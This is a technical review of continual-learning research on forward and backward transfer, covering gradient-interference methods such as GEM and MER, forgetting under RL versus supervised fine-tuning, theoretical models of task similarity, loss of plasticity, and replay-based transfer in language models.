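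Tiwari and Ji's method, SABER, updates an earlier task's prompt only if a test shows that the task appears related to the new one. One version of the test checks whether the changes the new task calls for resemble those the old task called for during training. SABER then removes the part of each update that lies in directions important to the old task and applies the rest. On two benchmarks of 15 language tasks, its BWT was positive for every model and task order, ranging from 0.1 to 3.1 points, while all the competing methods had negative BWT, though some were within noise of zero.

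Both the selection of related tasks and the restriction on updates seem necessary for positive backward transfer (BWT). With T5-Large on one benchmark, BWT was +1.95 with the full method, −1.78 without the selection and −0.75 without the restriction. The method took 34 to 45 per cent more computing time than standard prompt tuning.

It is less clear why the old tasks improve. Tiwari and Ji prove that their updates stay out of the protected directions and don't raise the loss on the *new* task. A small step orthogonal to the directions that mattered for an old task should leave that task's training loss about the same. This explains why the updates do little harm, but not why test accuracy on the old tasks rises.

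### Does less forgetting bring more forward transfer?

In Continual World, most of the methods that prevented forgetting also slowed the learning of later tasks. This seemed to contradict what we might expect, which is that a network that remembers more learns new tasks better because it has more to build on. Chen and colleagues argue that the result mixes the usefulness of the retained features with the effect of the method on learning. A method like EWC restricts the network's updates on the new task to protect the old ones, so the network may learn slowly even if its existing features are very useful.

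They therefore measure the features separately. After each task, they freeze a copy of the network's features and train a simple temporary classifier on them, using 5 to 100 examples per class from the next task. This classifier's accuracy is their forward transfer score. The main network trains on the new task as usual only after this measurement, so its restrictions don't affect the score.

Across methods and repeated runs, networks that forgot less usually had higher scores. For networks trained from scratch, with 5 to 20 examples per class, the rank correlation was about 0.9 on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, about 0.8 on ImageNet, and between 0.5 and 0.75 on three other benchmarks. It was only 0.3 to 0.4 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which every task contains one class from each of 20 broad categories. With a pre-trained network and five examples per class, the correlation on that benchmark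 was 0.16, which could easily be due to chance.

These correlations don't prove that remembering causes better transfer. The two methods that usually forgot least also trained on all the data from earlier tasks at every stage, which could improve both memory and features. With pre-trained networks, one method forgot more of the sequence than the best methods but had better forward transfer. Chen and colleagues point out that it had kept more of its ability on ImageNet, the pre-training data, so whether less forgetting goes with better transfer may depend on which earlier learning we count.

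The results are compatible with those from Continual World, because retained knowledge can be useful for a new task even when the method that retains it makes the task harder to learn. The follow-up by Wołczyk and colleagues supports this, since EWC's forward transfer became positive once the agent could use its old behaviour to collect data. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* uses a similar test but subtracts a baseline, so its scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

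### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Developers adapt language models to new tasks mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RL, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT at the same level of performance on the new task.

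One study compared forgetting under reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. It measured forgetting as the change in accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, relative to the pre-trained model, after training on one new task. This differs from backward transfer (BWT), which is measured over a sequence of tasks. The study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method achieved. Performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved with RL, but it fell substantially with SFT, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

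Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's answers on the *new* task. They measure this by the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In a small experiment with images, a curve based on this KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71 per cent.

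The small experiment also shows why the training data matter. The network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. RL let the network keep whichever correct answers it already favoured, whereas SFT on arbitrary labels forced it to change them. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, it forgot even less than RL. In another test, a language model trained only on its own correct answers retained its old abilities about as well as one trained with full RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise concludes that RL's advantage comes mainly from on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates during training.

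Later papers dispute both the size of the gap and its cause. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that much of the forgetting in SFT comes from choosing the learning rate and batch size only for performance on the new task. Settings with similar gains on tool use caused very different amounts of forgetting, and the one with the best tool-use score caused catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, so the disagreement is partly about whether they tried the right settings.

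Forgetting also depends on the source of the example answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that imitated answers from a larger Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model that imitated the same answers. The Qwen model even beat the models trained with RL on one difficult science benchmark. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason by showing, in a simple mathematical model, that learning the style of correct answers can disturb earlier knowledge even when the answers' content is consistent with it.

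*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) gives a direct counterexample to the KL explanation. Its RL model retained more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, despite having the larger KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

RL offers no general protection against forgetting either. The agents of Pusch and colleagues forgot catastrophically when they trained on the balancing tasks one after another without access to the earlier ones, as also happened with plain fine-tuning in Continual World. Those agents started from random weights and had to learn new behaviour for each task, whereas a pre-trained language model can often already produce some correct answers, so RL only has to make them more likely.

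## Why one task helps or harms another

Training on one task can change performance on another because both tasks use the same weights. For a single small training step, a simple formula gives the approximate size and sign of the effect. Over a whole sequence, the effect is harder to predict because each step changes the weights that the next step starts from.

### The effect of a single step

The gradient of a task's loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on task A moves the weights a short distance against A's gradient, from θ to θ − εg_A, where ε is the step size. Any small move changes task B's loss by about the inner product of the move with B's gradient, g_B. (The inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.) The effect of the step on B is therefore

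L_B(θ − εg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −ε (g_A · g_B)

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size, so it is negligible for small enough steps.

Take a network with only two weights, a step size of 0.01 and g_A = (2, 1). The step lowers A's own loss by about 0.01 × (2×2 + 1×1) = 0.05. Its effect on B depends on B's gradient:

| Gradient of task B | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in B's loss | Effect on B |
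|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.04 | Helps |
| (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | +0.03 | Harms |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | None |

A negative inner product means that the two gradients conflict, which can also happen when a network trains on both tasks at once.

The gradients of real tasks aren't random, because they come from the same network and often from similar inputs. If they were random, tasks would hardly affect each other, much as Hinton and colleagues had hoped in 1986. This is because two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always close to orthogonal, which means that their inner product is small compared with the product of their magnitudes.

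### Why the two directions differ over a sequence

The inner product is the same in either order, so from the same weights, a step on A changes B's loss by as much as a step of the same size on B would change A's. Forward and backward transfer still usually differ, because the later task starts from different weights.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with a loss of (x − 1)²/2 on task A and (x + y − 2)²/2 on task B. The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks. Training starts at (0, 0) and continues on each task until its loss is zero.

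| Stage | Weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Inner product of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | +2 |
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Halfway through B | (1.25, 0.25) | 0.031 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| After training on B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Training on A lowers B's loss from 2 to 0.5, so forward transfer is positive. Training on B then raises A's loss from 0 to 0.125, so backward transfer is negative. Changing y alone could reduce B's loss to zero, but gradient descent on B changes x and y equally, which moves x away from the value that was already right for A.

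The order matters too. If the network trains on B first, it moves straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which also solves A, so it forgets nothing.

The example also suggests why backward transfer is so often negative. When training on B begins, A's training loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no effect. As the weights move away, A's training loss can't fall below its minimum, and its curvature determines how steeply it rises. A's *test* loss may still fall, because the training examples rarely teach a network everything about a task, so some positive backward transfer is possible.

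### Blocking harmful steps

GEM, the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced together with the BWT and FWT scores, applies the formula directly. Before every step on the new task, it calculates the new task's gradient g and, from its stored examples, a gradient g_k for each earlier task k. It then checks whether

g · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

If so, the step should not raise the loss on any earlier task, and GEM takes it unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that meets all the conditions. With a single conflicting task, this means removing the part of g that points against g_k:

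g̃ = g − [(g · g_k) / (g_k · g_k)] g_k

In the harmful case above, the new task's gradient is (2, 1) and the old task's is (−2, 1). The formula gives g̃ = (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−2, 1) = (0.8, 1.6), which is orthogonal to the old task's gradient. The step now leaves the old task's loss unchanged and lowers the new task's loss by 0.032 instead of 0.05. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, g̃ would be zero and the network would learn nothing from the step.

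With several earlier tasks, GEM has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rewrite it so that it has one unknown per earlier task instead of one per weight. Calculating a separate gradient for every earlier task at every step takes more computation than solving this problem.

GEM's guarantee holds only for very small steps, and only for the loss on the stored examples, not on the earlier task as a whole. In *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on the gap between these two losses, and the bound shrinks as more examples are stored. GEM also does nothing to make future tasks easier to learn.

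Liu and colleagues also point to memory strength, a setting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mention only briefly. It adds a fixed multiple of each old task's gradient to the update, even when there is no conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set this multiple to 0.5 on all three benchmarks, so GEM was training on its stored examples. Its small positive BWT scores are therefore more likely to have come partly from extra training on the old tasks. Liu and colleagues found that memory strength raised average accuracy by 1.85 points on the shuffled digits and 1.55 points on the rotated ones. Greater memory strength also slowed progress on the new task.

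### Training for aligned gradients

GEM corrects conflicts as they arise. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, try to find weights at which fewer conflicts arise. They call a positive inner product between the gradients of two examples transfer and a negative one interference, in either direction of time. Their ideal objective for a pair of examples i and j is to minimise

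L_i + L_j − α (g_i · g_j)

where α sets how much alignment counts. A network can lower this objective by sharing weights between examples whose gradients agree and using separate weights for examples whose gradients conflict.

Minimising this objective directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation. Meta-Experience Replay (MER) instead approximates it with ordinary gradient steps. For each new example, MER draws old examples from a store and trains on old and new ones one at a time. It then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting values to their final values. Training on one example after another favours gradient alignment because the network calculates the second example's gradient after it has taken the first step. Averaged over both orders, the two steps are approximately equal to a step that lowers both losses plus a small step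 that increases the inner product of their gradients.

The table shows results for the 20-task digit benchmarks from 2017, with accuracy in per cent and BWT in points.

| Method | Stored examples | Rotations: final accuracy | Rotations: BWT | Permutations: final accuracy | Permutations: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 53.4 | −5.4 | 55.4 | −13.8 |
| GEM | 5,120 | 87.6 | +1.1 | 83.0 | +2.6 |
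| GEM | 200 | 67.4 | −18.0 | 55.4 | −24.4 |
| MER | 5,120 | 89.6 | +1.9 | 85.5 | −0.9 |
| MER | 200 | 77.4 | −5.6 | 73.5 | −10.0 |

With 200 stored examples, or one per class per task, GEM forgot much more than with 5,120. Its BWT was worse than that of plain training, partly because GEM had learned each task better and so had more accuracy to lose. The size of the store affected MER much less. On the permutations with the large store, MER had a lower BWT than GEM but a higher final accuracy, because it had learned each task to 86.4 per cent on average, compared with 80.5 per cent for GEM.

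Riemer and colleagues also checked whether MER changes the gradients as intended. During training, they compared the gradient on each new example with the gradients on five examples drawn at random from the full history, not just the store. With ordinary replay, the average inner product was −0.57 on the permutations and −1.65 on the rotations. With MER, it was +0.04 and +0.02. Smaller gradients also shrink the inner product, so its size is hard to interpret, but the change of sign suggests that the average new example no longer harmed the old ones.

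Unlike GEM, MER doesn't check individual steps, so any step may still harm an old task. Alignment among past examples is meant to extend to future ones, which is plausible if the future tasks resemble the past ones but not guaranteed. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) describes a method that aims more directly at forward transfer. When a new task begins, the method tries to align the task's gradient with that of the part of the network that learned the most similar earlier task.

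### Similar inputs in linear regression

The inner product depends on the current weights, so a developer can't use it to determine in advance which tasks will work well together. Theorists have instead tried to predict transfer from task similarity, mostly in models simple enough to solve exactly.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The paper assumes that the model has more weights than it needs for any one task, that one set of weights solves all the tasks perfectly, and that the model trains on each task until its loss is zero. Under these assumptions, training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, as in the two-weight example above.

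The tasks agree on the right answers and differ only in their inputs, so similarity here means the angle between the sets of directions that the two tasks' inputs cover. (With several directions per task there are several such angles.) Forgetting is the average training loss over all the tasks seen so far. After the model has alternated between two tasks for n rounds, the worst-case forgetting at angle θ is

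½ (cos²θ)^(2n−1) (1 − cos²θ)

After one round of training on two tasks in sequence, forgetting of the first task is zero when the angle between the tasks' input directions is 0 or 90 degrees, and largest at 45. At 0 degrees, the inputs cover the same directions, so the second task requires no change to the weights. At 90 degrees, the inputs are orthogonal, so the change doesn't affect the first task. At angles in between, the second task moves the weights partly along directions that matter to the first.

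Repeating the tasks changes which angle between them causes the most forgetting in the worst case. At 45 degrees, worst-case forgetting drops from 0.125 after one round to less than a millionth after ten. At 10 degrees, it is 0.015 after one round and still 0.008 after ten, because each round corrects so little of the error. The worst angle after ten rounds is about 13 degrees. An earlier analysis by Thang Doan and colleagues concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace the disagreement to a loose upper bound in that analysis, and find that its conclusion can hold only after several rounds.

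They also show that a model can forget nearly everything, even when one set of weights would solve every task, if each task differs only slightly from the one before but the last is almost orthogonal to most of the earlier ones. If a fixed set of tasks keeps coming back, forgetting tends to zero, whether the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or in random order. For random order, the bound on expected forgetting doesn't grow with the number of tasks, and in a simulation with 128 tasks, random order did better than the cycle.

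The effect of task similarity on forgetting also depends on how many weights the model has. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) analyses two linear regression tasks modelled on the shuffled-pixel benchmark. It finds that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity when the model has plenty of spare weights, but not when it has barely enough.

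### Different answers to the same inputs

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, make nearly the opposite assumption. The inputs always come from the same random distribution, but each task has its own ideal weights, so the same input can have different right answers in different tasks. They measure how similar two tasks are by the squared distance D² between their ideal weights. They measure error on new data, so training on a later task can improve performance on an earlier one.

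For two tasks without noise in the data, their formulas give simple conditions. Suppose the model has p weights and n training examples per task, with n smaller than p, and let r = 1 − n/p. If both tasks' ideal weights have length 1, then

gain on task 2 from having learned task 1 = r(1 − r)(1 − D²)

gain on task 1 from then learning task 2 = (1 − r)(r − D²)

A gain is a reduction in error, and the first formula compares the model with one that learned task 2 from zero weights. The paper's text describes a positive forward transfer score as a benefit, but its definition subtracts the errors in the other order, so a positive score would mean harm. Forward transfer is positive if D² is below 1, but backward transfer is positive only if D² is below r, which is always less than 1. The table uses half as many examples as weights, so r = 0.5.

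| Angle between the ideal weights | Forward gain | Backward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical tasks) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 30° | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| 50° | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| 90° | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 180° (opposite answers) | −0.75 | −1.75 |

When the tasks are 50 degrees apart, learning the first helps with the second, but learning the second harms performance on the first. Orthogonal tasks do considerable harm, unlike in the model of Evron and colleagues. They use the same inputs but need unrelated answers, so learning one overwrites the other.

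Adding weights to this model reduces forgetting, which disappears as the number of weights goes to infinity. But if the number of examples stays fixed, the model in that limit also learns almost nothing about new inputs, so low forgetting doesn't show that it learns well.

Lin, Ju and colleagues report that in a sequence of four tasks, making the first two *less* similar can reduce average forgetting, though by their formula this happens only if n is more than about 38 per cent of p. They suggest that varied early tasks let the model explore more features. The formula points to a less encouraging reason, which is that a dissimilar first task makes the model worse at the second task right after learning it, leaving less to forget.

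Their results on order also depend on whether the goal is to minimise forgetting or the final error. To minimise forgetting, dissimilar tasks should come early and next to each other. With two kinds of task in equal numbers, the best order alternates between them (they prove this for sequences of four and six tasks). If one task differs from all the others, it should come somewhere between second place and the middle. To minimise the final error, however, the most dissimilar task should come first. A developer who can choose the order should probably care more about the final error.

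Small experiments with a neural network on handwritten digits agreed with the predictions about forgetting. The theory also predicts that recent tasks influence a new task more than older ones do. Lin, Ju and colleagues therefore changed an existing method so that it relies more on recent related tasks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.5 to 75.3 per cent, and backward transfer (BWT) rose from −0.9 to +0.1 points.

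### Features and readouts

Linear models can't learn new features, which are intermediate quantities that a network calculates from its input and combines into an answer. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analyses a network that can. A "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of one fixed "teacher" network and then those of another. The student has two hidden units, enough for both teachers, and a separate output layer for each task. It trains on unlimited fresh data, and the theory becomes exact as the input dimension goes to infinity. The paper measures task similarity as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights.

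Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can use a separate hidden unit for each teacher when the teachers are unrelated, but has trouble separating teachers that partly overlap. Students with similar teachers learned the second task faster just after the switch but later got stuck, and only students whose teachers were nearly unrelated learned it fully. Lee and colleagues measure transfer as the fall in error since the switch, without a reference model. However, they note that a student starting from random weights would have learned the second teacher without trouble, so forward transfer was eventually negative by the learning-time definition.

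Two tasks can be similar in their features or in their readouts, the rules that turn features into answers. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into small and large, can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. In simulations with wider networks, when one kind of similarity was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal.

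*Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) finds in a linear teacher-student model that transfer and retention are both especially poor when tasks have similar input features but dissimilar readouts, while dissimilar features with similar readouts are fairly harmless. This is close to Osgood's 1949 rule that interference is greatest when the same stimuli require different responses.

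The finding that intermediate similarity is worst covers several different claims, because "similarity" can refer to the inputs, the ideal weights, the features or the readouts. Lin, Ju and colleagues try to reconcile the finding with their model by treating tasks that share features but need opposing answers as the intermediate case, though by their measure such tasks are the least similar. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis that similarly found that tasks whose "signal vectors" point in opposite directions cause the most forgetting. The paper objects that such theories predict which tasks will interfere but don't explain what happens to the network's internal representations.

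Recent theory also covers settings where the weights never change. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies models that learn from examples in their prompt. Examples from earlier tasks make the prediction less dependent on the few examples of the current task, but they also pull it towards the earlier tasks' answers. The benefit is larger than the harm when the angle between the tasks' ideal weights is small. When the angle is large, the harm is larger, so transfer can be negative even though no weights are overwritten.

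The amount of data per task also affects transfer. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), networks trained on the shuffled digits and CIFAR-100 tended to have higher accuracy and better backward transfer when each task had less data.

### People and networks learning two rules

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and simple neural networks the same two tasks. In each task, a learner had to place six plants on a ring, once for summer and once for winter. A plant's winter position was always a fixed angle from its summer position, for example 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials of task A, the learner did 120 trials of task B, with six new plants, and then returned to task A. The 305 participants were in three groups, which differed in how task B's rule related to task A's:

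- **Same:** the angle stayed the same.
- **Near:** it changed by 30 degrees.
- **Far:** it changed by 180 degrees.

Each person had a matching two-layer linear network that saw the same plants in the same order.

Holton and colleagues measured transfer by comparing winter accuracy in the last round of task A with that in the first round of task B. Accuracy fell least in the Same group and most in the Far group. The difference in accuracy between Near and Far was 0.13 to 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval), and between Same and Far it was 0.19 to 0.29. They measured interference by estimating how likely a person was to use task B's rule on returning to task A. This probability was 0.08 to 0.31 higher in the Near group than in the Far group.

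The networks showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. Those in the Near condition applied the new rule to the old plants throughout, while those in the Far condition went back to the old rule without any interference. Internally, the networks represented similar rules in the same few dimensions and very different rules in separate ones. Sharing dimensions appears to have sped up learning of the second rule but overwritten the first.

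Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", applied one rule to all the plants. They learned task B faster and did better on a plant whose winter position they had never seen, but suffered more interference afterwards. "Splitters" avoided interference and remembered individual plants better, but transferred less. Networks initialized with different weight sizes reproduced both patterns.

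The human evidence has two weaknesses. No group learned task B without first learning task A, so the experiment shows that the Near group transferred more than the Far group, but not whether task A helped or harmed the Far group overall. The analysis of interference also left out people who failed to learn task B, 21 of the 101 in the Near group and only 7 of the 101 in the Far group, so those who remained may not be typical.

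The results are hard to reconcile with Osgood's single surface for both forward and backward transfer, because the more similar rule led to better forward transfer but worse backward transfer. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in both people and a neural network when two tasks were similar but not identical.

### Losing the ability to learn

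Earlier training can also harm a new task that has no particular conflict with the old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the sequence to 77 per cent on the 2,000th task, about the level of a linear network.

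Task similarity can't explain this decline, because the pairs of classes were random and later tasks were no less related to their predecessors than early ones. Forgetting can't explain it either, because each score is for a task the network has just trained on. By the end, forward transfer was roughly −12 points relative to a fresh network.

Networks seem to lose plasticity through gradual changes to their weights. Some units stop responding to any input, so training can no longer adjust them. The remaining weights grow large, which makes each training step small by comparison, and the features become less varied. Dohare and colleagues found that networks kept their plasticity if training continually added randomness. Their method regularly gives new random weights to a small share of the least-used units.

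The inner product of the gradients cannot be used to detect this problem, because it predicts how a step on one task immediately changes the loss on another, but not how well the network will learn from later steps.

Negative transfer in reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Ahn and colleagues found failures that a general loss of plasticity doesn't explain, since agents that failed at one task could still learn the next. Remedies for lost plasticity didn't reliably prevent these failures, but resetting the whole network did. The cause therefore seems to be something the agent carries over from a particular earlier task, though it isn't clear that any of the similarity measures above would have predicted which pairs of tasks lead to failure.

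## What carries knowledge from one task to another

Tasks that share weights can affect each other at every training step. A developer can also pass on what a model has learned by keeping examples of an earlier task and training the model on them again, or by keeping written notes that the model reads before it starts a new task. Shared weights, stored examples and written notes allow different directions of transfer and have different drawbacks.

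| Carrier | Effect on later tasks | Effect on earlier tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that every task goes on changing | Positive or negative | Positive or negative, usually negative | No protection for earlier tasks |
| Frozen weights, with new ones added for each task | Positive or negative | None | A model that grows with every task |
| Stored examples | Positive or negative | Positive or negative | Storage, extra training and access to old data |
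| External memory that the model reads | Positive or negative | Positive or negative | More text to search and read at every use |

### Frozen weights and one-way transfer

In ordinary fine-tuning, a new task starts from the weights that earlier tasks left behind and then changes them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, kept the reuse and removed the changes. They train an ordinary network on the first task, which they call a column, and freeze it. For the second task they add a new column with its own random weights. Each layer of the new column reads the output of the layer below it in both columns:

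h = φ(W·a_new + U·a_old)

Here a_new and a_old are the outputs of the layer below in the new and old columns, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights W and U. The new column can build on the old features through U if they are useful, and training can bring U close to zero if they aren't. Each later column takes input from all the earlier ones.

No connection runs from a new column back to an old one, so the network computes its answers to the first task exactly as before. BWT is therefore zero, and training on later tasks can neither harm nor help performance on earlier ones.

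Forward transfer can still be negative, for example if the new column relies on old features that fit a few training examples by chance. Rusu and colleagues measured learning-time forward transfer, comparing their networks with a single column that learned the new task alone. On Atari games and three-dimensional mazes, their networks did better than common forms of pre-training and fine-tuning.

The main drawback is size, because every new column connects to all earlier ones. Ten tasks need 45 sets of lateral connections, and 20 tasks need 190. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) makes each set smaller by replacing a full d × d matrix with two thin ones that have 2rd weights in total. With layers of 256 units and r = 8, that is 4,096 weights instead of 65,536, though the number of sets still grows with the square of the number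 of tasks. The same design gives each earlier column a gate with a value between 0 and 1. This value shows how much the new column draws on the earlier one, but not whether the old features help. Testing that requires a comparison with a column trained alone. Choosing the right column also requires knowing which task an example belongs to.

### Stored examples and headroom

Developers mostly use replay to keep a model from forgetting earlier tasks. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues also use it to help a language model learn a new task. While the model learns the new task, it also trains on examples from the earlier tasks that seem most likely to help.

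They first ask whether a task has anything to gain. Let S(N) be the test accuracy of a model after it trains on N examples of the target task alone. The task's headroom at N is

headroom(N) = S(500) − S(N)

The experiments normally use 50 examples per task, so headroom is usually the accuracy that ten times more target data would add. On one arithmetic task, accuracy rose from 0.397 with 10 examples to 0.588 with 500, so the headroom at 10 examples was 0.191. When half of the training used examples from a well-chosen earlier task instead, accuracy with 10 target examples rose by 0.066, about a third of the headroom. Training on 20 target examples alone would have given about the same accuracy.

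So replay saved roughly ten labelled examples of the new task by using 500 examples of another task. This is worthwhile if the old examples are already in storage, but the gain is too small to justify collecting them. The arithmetic task also showed an unusually large benefit. Gains were smaller on the other four classification tasks, and they turned into losses with more target data because the old examples took training time away from the new task.

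A benchmark without headroom can't show this kind of benefit, because even more data on the task itself hardly improves the result. Meng and colleagues found this on a common suite of 15 language tasks, where ten times more data raised a small instruction-tuned model's accuracy by only 0.02 on average. They also tried 14 ways of reusing weights from the most helpful earlier task. The best raised accuracy by 0.005, which was within the noise, and on average the 14 lowered it by 0.008. Methods that differ greatly in how well they transfer knowledge could therefore get nearly identical scores on this suite. Harm would still be visible, so such a benchmark can make transfer look negative overall, as can the reinforcement learning tasks on which the reference agents already succeeded almost every time.

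Another task could in principle teach something that 500 target examples don't, so headroom isn't a strict upper limit. Low headroom can mean either that a model has mastered a task or that the task is too hard for more data to help. Headroom also depends on the model. The gain from the best earlier task shrank as Qwen2.5 models got larger, reaching zero at 7 billion weights, on TRACE, a sequence of tasks ranging from classifying central-bank statements to completing code.

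Even when a benchmark leaves room for improvement, it may contain no tasks that could help each other. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) criticized benchmarks built to assess forgetting for not controlling how related their tasks are. It proposed some sequences whose last task resembles the first but has different inputs or outputs, and others whose tasks are all unrelated.

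### Do starting weights lose their advantage?

Meng and colleagues also compared carriers on five pairs of tasks. Each model was a frozen language model with an adapter, a small set of added trainable weights. The researchers kept the earlier task and the training budget the same and changed only what carried over from the earlier task to the new one.

| What the new task receives | Mean final accuracy |
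|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4472 |
| The earlier task's adapter as starting weights | No gain |
| A weak pull towards that adapter throughout training | 0.4526 |
| A strong pull towards it | 0.4410 |
| The earlier task's examples, mixed into training | 0.4547 |

The starting weights gave an early advantage that disappeared as training continued. The weak pull produced about 70 per cent of the gain that stored examples did. Meng and colleagues conclude that a carrier must stay present throughout training, and that it matters less whether the carrier consists of weights or data. This would also explain the success of Progressive Networks, whose frozen columns supply the old features at every step.

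However, the whole gain from stored examples is only 0.0075, and the strong pull made the result worse even though it was just as persistent. The conclusion also depends on measuring accuracy at the end. A measure based on the area under the learning curve would count the early advantage as positive transfer. Starting weights can't be useless in general, since pre-training supplies them, and in the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues its benefit lasted through fine-tuning when data were scarce. The comparison does show that a small adapter from one earlier task can lose its value within 500 training steps.

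### Which earlier task to use

For each ordered pair of the eight TRACE tasks, Meng and colleagues trained a model on 50 examples from the target task and an equal number from the other task. They compared its loss with that of a model trained on the target examples alone. In the table, a minus sign means the other task helped by lowering the loss.

| Target task | Most helpful source | Least helpful source |
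|---|---|---|
| Stance of Chinese texts (C-STANCE) | Central-bank statements, −0.07 | German news, +0.06 |
| Central-bank statements (FOMC) | Stance of Chinese texts, −0.18 | Meeting summaries and German news, −0.02 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | Central-bank statements, −0.09 | German news, +0.27 |
| Arithmetic (NumGLUE-cm) | Meeting summaries, −0.26 | Science questions, +0.26 |
| Arithmetic (NumGLUE-ds) | The other arithmetic task, −0.88 | German news, 0.00 |

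The remaining three targets, which require longer written answers, benefited from every source. Ten of the 56 pairs were harmful, and four of those had science questions as the target. The effect also depended on direction. Training on science questions made performance on the first arithmetic task much worse, while training on that task slightly improved performance on science questions.

Meng and colleagues use gradients to predict the best source for each target, which avoids training on every pair of tasks. Because gradients change with the weights, the researchers calculate every task's average gradient at the same starting adapter, over ten small batches. They then pick the earlier task whose gradient direction is most similar to the target's. This method picked the best source for four of the eight targets, and for four of the five in the table. A random choice would succeed about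 one time in seven. Measures of input similarity found the best source for at most two targets.

Choosing which earlier task to transfer from matters less when the tasks are all of one kind. On a sequence of eight types of arithmetic problem, mixing all the earlier tasks worked slightly better than choosing one. Transfer still lowered accuracy for 25 of the 56 task pairs, though never by more than 0.03.

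### Selected replay over a whole sequence

The full method, Transfer-Selective Replay (TSR), draws old examples more often from tasks with similar gradients. It also stores a copy of the adapter after every task and trains the model to keep its outputs close to those of the relevant copy. The table shows results on TRACE, with 50 training examples per task.

| Model size and method | Accuracy right after training | Final accuracy | BWT |
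|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, plain sequence | 0.398 | 0.264 | −0.134 |
| 0.5 billion, replay from all earlier tasks | 0.427 | 0.451 | +0.025 |
| 0.5 billion, TSR | 0.439 | 0.475 | +0.035 |
| 7 billion, plain sequence | 0.660 | 0.584 | −0.076 |
| 7 billion, replay from all earlier tasks | 0.662 | 0.656 | −0.006 |
| 7 billion, TSR | 0.670 | 0.684 | +0.014 |

Stored examples clearly improved both forward and backward transfer with the small model. The evidence that selecting them improves forward transfer is weaker. TSR's advantage over ordinary replay right after training is 0.012 for the small model, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. TSR also differs from ordinary replay in ways other than how it selects examples.

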